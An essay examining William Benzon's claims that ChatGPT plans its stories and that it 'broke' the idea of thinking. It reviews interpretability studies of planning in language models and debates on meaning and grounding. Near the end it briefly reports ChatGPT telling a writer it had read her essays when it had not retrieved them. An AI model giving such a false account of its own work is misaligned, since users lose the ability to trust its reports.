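A program that picks the opening first and the ending later will produce this combination in 72% of its stories, the same rate as a program that draws complete stories from a library with the same proportions. Sampling step by step can therefore reproduce any amount of large-scale structure, so Benzon's well-formed stories are not evidence against step-by-step sampling.

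But the rule doesn't explain how a network gets the 0.9 right. The network might represent the celebration from the first word and write towards it. Or it might give celebrations no weight until the dragon is calm, and then assign them a high probability. As with the story segments, we can't tell which from the stories alone.

### Benzon's revision

On 21 February Benzon changed his position and accepted that ChatGPT does "purely next token prediction". He wrote that the plan is stored in the weights, "smeared" over many of them, and that the model in effect reassembles it for each token. He added that he wasn't committed to the word "plan".

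Benzon conceded a good deal here. He had warned in his post that the next-word description might be "flat-out wrong", but his argument no longer depended on that, or on a plan that persists separately from the text. He was still confusing weights with activations, though. The weights are the same when the model writes about Princess Aurora as when it writes a Cornish pasty recipe, so they can hold a general ability to tell stories but not the course of this particular story. When a commenter asked whether the unchosen number was smeared over the weights too, Benzon answered that lots of things are.

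A plan for Aurora's story would have to be in the activations. Benzon could still be right that the activations represent something about later text, and that this representation influences the tokens leading up to that text. From here on, "plan" means a representation of this kind. Researchers can test for one by changing the representation and seeing what the model writes.

### Rhymes chosen in advance

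In 2023 the best evidence anyone offered Benzon was Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. It had developed an internal representation of the board that researchers could later manipulate. Benzon compared his story trajectory to this board. But a board position summarizes the moves so far, so representing it is more like knowing which part of a story one has reached than knowing how the story ends.

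Two years later, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) provided direct evidence of planning by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. A single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute network with components, called features, that often each represent one recognizable concept. They gave Claude a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

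Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit". Injecting "green" changed the final word only if they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time, usually after rewording the line to fit.

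This is a plan in the full sense, so a model trained to predict tokens can have one. It is less clear how often this happens. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues looked for the same thing in 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the ends of lines that rhyme with, say, "sing", did the same for lines that rhyme with "light", and added the difference to the activations at a single token at the end of a new first line. Before the change, Google's Gemma 2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, the new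 rhyme appeared about as often as a normal one.

To check whether the middle of the line prepares for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the last word, then had the model fill in the last word again. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers steered answers to questions towards a different noun, the article before it also changed to match, from "an" before "eye" to "a" before "heart". They concluded that this kind of planning is universal in language models.

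That is probably too strong. In most of their models, the change worked well only at the last word of the first line, which is the word the model has to rhyme with. Changing the activations there may only alter the sound the model later uses to pick a rhyme, as if the line had ended differently. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested this by copying activations from a line with one rhyme into a line with another, either at the last word or at the line break. The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the new rhyme in the largest model of each family.

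| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

None of the 11 smaller models exceeded 7% at the line break. Yet in many of them, Ma and Rui could train a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the coming rhyme from the activations there. Most models didn't use this information and relied on the earlier rhyme word instead. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap is large.

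*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A plan must cause the model to write the later word and also shape the words before it so that they fit. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" because "accountant" is coming. The 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". Suppressing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the errors.

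Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in couplets. They could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the line leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original line did. Typically the model wrote most of the line with little planning, detected that the line was nearly over, and then retrieved the rhyme sound from earlier text. This seems to conflict with the result of Maar and colleagues, who also tested Qwen models, but the difference is partly due to the tests. A weak tendency to plan is enough to beat chance but not to make one line clearly better than another.

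Planning increased with model size in this study. The largest model in these open-model experiments had 70 billion parameters, so today's leading models may well plan more.

### Longer responses

Benzon's claim was about whole stories, and a rhyme is unusually easy to plan because the first line determines the sound. Ma and Rui found that, in ordinary text, probes for a token eight places ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. This is evidence against a plan that fixes exact words, but weaker evidence against the kind of plan Benzon described, which didn't specify words.

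Dong and colleagues (2025) looked for larger properties of a response. They asked models to write stories and trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the models had written anything. They counted it as planning when the probes could predict features of the story. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of these experiments by giving models the opening sentence of a children's story and asking for a second sentence that introduces a new animal. For Llama-3 8B, a probe was fairly good at predicting which of four animals would appear, scoring between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

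They then replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The story switched to the new animal less than 10% of the time, and in most cases the original animal still appeared, so the model wasn't relying on a choice stored at that token. But they left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and the model could have worked out the same animal from it again. Benzon's "reassembling" would produce much the same result, but so would a model that picks the animal only when it reaches that point in the story.

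### Numbers nobody chose

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the thought experiment about the number in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and asked, in separate trials, whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. If a model has chosen a number and answers honestly, its rates of "yes" across the ten questions must add up to 1.

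For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05, meaning they answered no to almost everything. One version of GPT-4o came close to the right total, at 1.085, but this seems to be luck, because its total was 2.18 with three numbers to choose from and 0.08 with twenty. In a related game about a secret object, the same model contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average.

Models can answer consistently with a secret choice when that choice is written in the text. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to choose secretly among ten options, and its later answers were spread across all ten. When they wrote a particular secret choice into its context, it gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. Models can also represent something they aren't writing about. *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* reports that a model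 told to think about a concept while repeating an unrelated sentence represents the concept more strongly than one told not to think about it. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* extends the effect to models as small as 270 million parameters. In these cases, however, the instructions supply the concept, so the model doesn't choose it.

Models make some choices only while forming the answer. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) describes models given two documents that supported different answers. While a Qwen model was forming its answer, its activations almost perfectly indicated which document it was following, with a score of 0.994 where 0.5 is chance. The signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt.

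The commenter was therefore right about numbers, at least for most of the models tested. This doesn't show whether the commenter was right about stories, because "Tell me a story" heavily favours some endings over others, while nothing in the number prompt singles out 63.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, often where the user can't see it. The network still works only from the text so far, but that text now includes the reasoning, which can contain an outline of the story. Maar and colleagues call this explicit planning, to distinguish it from implicit planning in the model's activations.

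In February 2023, at a reader's suggestion, Benzon asked ChatGPT to plan a story, tell it, and attach the plan at the end. ChatGPT posted the plan first and then told a story that matched it. When he asked for a story without any planning, ChatGPT told its usual kind of story, and he could not tell whether it had planned.

In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) offer a proof that a chatbot hosting the game can't guarantee consistent answers while more than one word is still possible, if it sees only the public conversation and has no private written reasoning to consult. Suppose two words still fit the board and the player guesses a letter that only one of them contains. The right reply depends on which word is the secret one, but the chatbot can base its reply only on the conversation, which is the same for either word.

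The proof assumes that the same conversation can fit different secret words. A chatbot that always derived the same word from the opening message could work it out again each turn and stay consistent, which is the kind of reassembly Benzon had in mind. Baldelli and colleagues found that the models didn't manage this in practice. They stopped each game after four turns, asked for the word in one copy of the conversation, and tested other possible words in further copies. Four open models that saw only the conversation were consistent in 2% to 12% of games. When the researchers kept the models' written reasoning from turn to turn, the figure rose to between 82% and 98%.

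Chat services usually discard that reasoning between turns, and the researchers documented the same failure in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A story told in a single response doesn't have this problem, because the outline stays in the text until the story is finished. But this can't support Benzon's original claim, because the ChatGPT of early 2023 wrote his stories without any such outline.

### The scale of a whole story

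None of these experiments follows an implicit plan through a whole story. The clearest causal results concern a single line of verse, in which the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break. The animal experiment covers one sentence. Pochinkov (2025), whose work Hanna and Ameisen discuss, tried to read the topic of a coming paragraph from the activations just before it starts. This comes closest to Benzon's segments, but reading a topic from the activations doesn't show that the model uses it.

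One way to test Benzon's claim would be to look inside the model for a representation of the ending while it writes the first paragraph of a story like Aurora's, then change that representation from a celebration to a defeat without changing the text already written. If he is right, the middle of the story should change too, with the princess's song starting to fail well before the last paragraph.

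## Why Benzon said ChatGPT had broken the idea of thinking

In his January 2023 working paper, Benzon accepted the old arguments "from intention" that machines cannot think, but after two months with ChatGPT he found its behaviour hard to square with them: "Damn it! It looks like a duck." His argument about thinking starts from this conflict and doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT plans its stories. The best known of the arguments "from intention" is John Searle's Chinese room of 1980, in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for answering Chinese messages. The answers may be perfect, but the person understands none of them, and Searle argued that the same is true of a computer running a program.

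Benzon left the conflict unresolved and put the concept of thought "between phenomenological brackets", meaning that he suspended judgement about it while continuing to examine it. One reason was that neither side in the public argument could explain what ChatGPT did. People who compared it to drunken monkeys at typewriters could point to its many mistakes but couldn't account for the coherence of its stories. Enthusiasts who saw it as a step towards general intelligence could only say that the models were opaque.

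His other reason was that "to think" is a common-sense idea with no technical definition. Saying that people think and ChatGPT doesn't fails to explain what people do differently, and it gives engineers no hint about how to improve ChatGPT. Benzon concluded that the idea of thought "has little intellectual value" for some purposes, such as distinguishing human behaviour from that of advanced AI.

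This is much narrower than the paper's full title, which says that ChatGPT "has broken the idea of thinking". Benzon wrote that people do think and that advanced AIs "most likely" do not. He is using the word to draw a distinction he considers it bad at drawing, which creates some tension, but he probably means that the verdict is right but uninformative. He expected researchers to turn the question of whether machines can think into a technical one that they could answer.

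### Earlier attempts to deal with the word

Benzon had tried to define "to think" long before ChatGPT, in a 1976 article for the journal *MLN*. He defined the informal concept within one of the semantic networks that Hays's group used. In Benzon's (2011) example, such a network links "dog" to "animal". Such a definition places a word among the other concepts in a person's mind. It describes what people mean by "think" but doesn't specify what a brain or a computer must do to think. He sees a similar approach to the common-sense notion in *First Person* (2000), an essay with a network model of how pronouns let speakers refer to themselves.

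Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing thought the question too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

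Benzon agrees with Turing that "Can machines think?" is a poor question, but he wants to replace it with a question about mechanism. Turing's game tests behaviour, and for Benzon, ChatGPT's humanlike behaviour created the problem. In 1950, the year Turing proposed his game, Claude Shannon wrote that a machine that played chess skilfully would force us either to admit that thinking can be mechanized or to restrict our concept of thinking further, but Benzon does neither.

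### Whether a useful word needs a technical definition

The step from "no technical definition" to "little intellectual value" is weak. Benzon supplied a counterexample two months later in *The issue of meaning in large language models (LLMs)* (2023), where he contrasted salt with NaCl. People recognize salt mainly by its taste, while NaCl is a term from a chemical theory that he dates to the nineteenth century. Cooks could tell salt from sugar for thousands of years without that theory, and chemists needed the everyday word to know which substance to analyse. Benzon's experiments also rely on "story" and "coherence", which have no agreed technical definition either.

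Benzon could have made a better argument. The word "salt" is useful because the everyday signs of salt, such as its taste and the way it dissolves and preserves meat, usually occur together. The signs of thinking used to occur together too. Anyone who could write a new story on request or discuss justice also had a body, purposes and a life outside the conversation. ChatGPT can write the story without having any of these, so the word "thinking" no longer tells us what else is true of the writer.

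This is a reason to specify which sign of thinking we mean. It applies to "think" but not to every informal word, and "think" still has some uses. For example, saying that a model "thought" before answering is clear enough if it means that the model wrote out intermediate steps.

### Intention, relationality and adhesion

Benzon suggested in the LessWrong discussion of his March post that we might have to retire "meaning" as well, because it doesn't help explain how language models work. But he had also analyzed the word in the post itself, which collects two comments he left on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog.

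Benzon divides meaning into an intentional part and a semantic part. Intention is what a speaker is doing with the words. Intonation can make "John is absent today" a statement or a question without changing the semantic part, which consists of relationality and adhesion. Relationality is a word's links to other words. For example, "pine" and "oak" are linked to "tree", which is linked to "grow", "die" and "burn". Benzon credits the linguist Sydney Lamb with the underlying idea that a word's meaning depends on its position in a network. Adhesion is a concept's link to the physical world, such as the link between "salt" and a taste.

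Abstract words are harder to explain, because nobody can see or taste charity. Benzon answers that the concept of charity attaches to the whole pattern in Hays's definition, a kindness without thought of reward, rather than to any single word in it. ChatGPT could evidently pick out such patterns in text, as it did with justice in the burning-tower story. But if Benzon is right, its version of the concept still had no link to the world, because the people and good deeds in the pattern were also only words to it.

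Benzon rejects the parrot label but still thinks that a text-only model lacks part of meaning. He calls such models "relational engines". He agrees with the parrot argument that they have no intentions and no contact with the world, but denies that their output is haphazard.

The two sides also define meaning differently. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Bender and Koller defined it in 2020 as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what the speaker wants to communicate. That definition excludes a word's relations to other words, which Benzon counts as part of meaning, so some of this dispute is about what the word "meaning" covers.

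### The coloured dots

To show what a text-only model has to work with, Benzon imagined replacing every word in every text with a coloured dot, always using the same colour for the same word, and training a transformer on the strings of dots. The transformer would learn how the dots are distributed, and anyone could prompt it with dots and get dots back. Benzon holds that there is no meaning anywhere in this process. Yet if someone swapped the words back in, people could read the result.

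The example is barely hypothetical, since a language model already receives each token as an identification number. It shows that the model has no access to whatever links "apple" to apples, but not that the dots carry no information about the world. A commenter on Aaronson's blog pointed out that a sentence about a man riding a horse is likelier than one with the two nouns swapped, since men ride horses, and that the dot versions of these sentences would differ in the same way.

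Benzon also argued that texts can't contain meaning, because otherwise we could read languages we had never learned. This doesn't follow, because the Linear B tablets of ancient Greece and Crete still contained records of sheep and grain during the three thousand years or so when nobody could read them.

### The unknown library

A LessWrong commenter called gjm made the best objection. gjm imagined people much like us, in a different world, who receive everything ever written in English, without any pictures. gjm thought that thousands of researchers would eventually work out most of the language, though they might never find out which of our hands is the left. Page numbers would give them the numerals, and works of mathematics would lead them to words such as "number" and "prime". They would recognize the inverse-square law and guess at "planet", "star" and "year" from the text around it,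 then use "year" to work out "summer" and "winter".

gjm asked whether this library has adhesion. If it does, turning words into dots doesn't remove adhesion. If it doesn't, how do the readers learn anything about our world?

Benzon first replied that the case was too complicated. He asked how the researchers would find the word for apple, especially if their world had no apples. When gjm sketched the steps above, Benzon called them hand-waving. His reply is unconvincing, because the objection requires only that the researchers learn a fair amount, however slowly. There is also some evidence that the general method works. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cites work in which aligning word representations learned from text in different languages made translation possible without any prior information about which words matched.

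His better reply was that adhesion is a process in a device, such as a brain, and not a property of texts. This answers gjm's question, because the readers supply the adhesion. They have seen stars and felt winters, so when they match the relations in the library to relations in their own world, the words attach to things they have experienced. A model trained only on the library has no such experience. The library therefore shows that text contains a great deal of information about the world, but not that a system with only the text would have adhesion.

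Later work supports gjm's view of how much a reader can get from structure. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replaced most or all of the content words in passages with nonsense. Language models could still recover much of the sense, turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". But these models had already been trained on English, while gjm's researchers would not know the language.

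### The Higgs boson

gjm's other example is harder for Benzon. Scientists at CERN estimate the mass of the Higgs boson, the result passes through several layers of writing, and gjm ends up saying that the particle is much heavier than a proton. A language model can arrive at the same sentence by the same route. In both cases, contact with the world happens only at the start.

gjm asked what the difference was, and Benzon never answered directly. He could have said that a person's word "heavy" goes back to lifting things, while every word in the model leads only to more words. That preserves a difference between their vocabularies as a whole. But for the sentence about the Higgs boson, the person and the model seem to be in much the same position.

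The example also shows that adhesion combines reference to a thing and sensory contact with it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* discusses work by Coelho Mollo and Millière, who distinguish five kinds of grounding: referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic. Benzon's relationality is close to the relational kind and his intention to the communicative kind, but his adhesion covers both the referential and sensorimotor kinds. Most of us can refer to the Higgs boson without sensory contact, so a model might also have reference alone.

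Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that reference requires internal states to carry information about the thing referred to through a causal connection, and a history of selection to have given those states the function of carrying it. gjm's chain from CERN to the model plausibly meets the first condition. Next-token prediction less clearly meets the second, since it rewards likely text whether or not the text is true. Fine-tuning that rewards correct answers is more likely to meet it.

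gjm also noticed that Benzon was inconsistent, treating "meaning" as a problematic word for language models while asserting that they have none. "Relationality without adhesion" is more precise, but gjm wanted to know whether the lack of meaning implied anything about what models can do. Benzon later proposed that without access to the world, a model cannot distinguish truth from confabulation. This is too strong. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which large models could estimate how likely they were to answer a question correctly.

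### Other positions on meaning

Researchers disagree about whether a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of natural language processing researchers in which about half agreed that it could.

Piantadosi and Hill belong to the more optimistic half. They think meaning comes mainly from conceptual role, the way a concept relates to other concepts. For example, "justice" has no object we can point to. Nobody could list everything that might serve as a postage stamp, but we know that people buy one and attach it to a letter to have it delivered. Conceptual role is very close to Benzon's relationality. But Benzon makes adhesion a separate component, while Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role that enriches an existing meaning, as the discovery of H₂O enriched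 "water".

They also argue that we can't tell what meanings a model has from its training data or architecture, only from how its internal states relate to one another. This counts against the coloured dots argument, which relies on the training data. Durt, Froese and Fuchs are closer to Benzon's overall view. They think models can capture much of meaning without mental capacities, because it lies in common patterns of language use.

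Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) take the opposite extreme in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that only the speaker's intention settles whether "A bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Since language models lack such intentions, they conclude, the models' outputs have no literal meaning. Benzon thinks philosophers who reduce meaning to intention are wrong, so he can accept that ChatGPT has no intentions without accepting this conclusion.

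Part of their case resembles the coloured dots. They imagine English*, a language with English syntax but very different meanings, and argue that a model trained on it would learn the same weights if the statistics were the same. But its speakers would have to write the same sentences as often as English speakers do while meaning something else by them. That is hard to imagine unless the things they write about are arranged much like the things in our world.

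They also argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector in both senses. This is true only of the vector that enters the network. The activations computed from it depend on the earlier words, so they can differ between a passage about a cave and one about a cricket match.

Mandelkern and Linzen take a position similar to gjm's. A student who has read a single false sentence about the mathematician Peano can still refer to him, because the name comes with a history of use. A model trained on texts that are part of that history may be able to do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply, following the philosopher Saul Kripke, that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do, so someone who calls a pet aardvark Napoleon isn't referring to the emperor.

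Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, avoid much of this by separating what a sentence means from the system that produced it. In one of their examples, a doctor means to text their child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but accidentally sends it to a nurse. The nurse can still rightly claim to have followed instructions, because the words have a public meaning regardless of what the doctor intended. Stone and Stojnić think a chatbot's sentences also have ordinary meanings, even if the chatbot has no mind.

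They add that critics of chatbots must assume that a chatbot's sentences have meaning. ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading every word of her essays when it had not retrieved them, and that statement can be false only if it means something. This is a good reason to reject Benzon's claim that meaning exists only in people's heads, but it doesn't affect his claim about what a text-only model lacks.

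### Models trained on images

Benzon limited his argument to models trained on text. When a LessWrong commenter accused him of making humans special, he replied that multimodal devices have access to the physical world, adding, "That changes things." *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise suggests that models combining text with images or other sensory data could ground their words in that data. The leading models now accept images, so the coloured dots no longer describe everything they learn from.

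An image also reaches the network as numbers, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a transformer can't know whether its vectors encode sentences, proteins or the brain activity of a fish. This shouldn't trouble Benzon, because the brain also receives only nerve impulses, and adhesion depends on whether a sensory process connects the concept to the thing.

Images help more with some words than others. A photograph can connect "dog" to how dogs look, but the meaning of Benzon's example, "salt", depends mostly on taste. Piantadosi and Hill report that models trained on several kinds of data match human judgements better than text-only models, though in 2022 even these models could not simulate how their own behaviour would affect their surroundings.

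Piantadosi and Hill cite one study in which a text-only model recovered key parts of the geometry of colour space, and another in which a few grounded examples were enough for language models to align their structure with the real one. For a word like "red", adhesion may therefore add fairly little to what a model has already learned from text.
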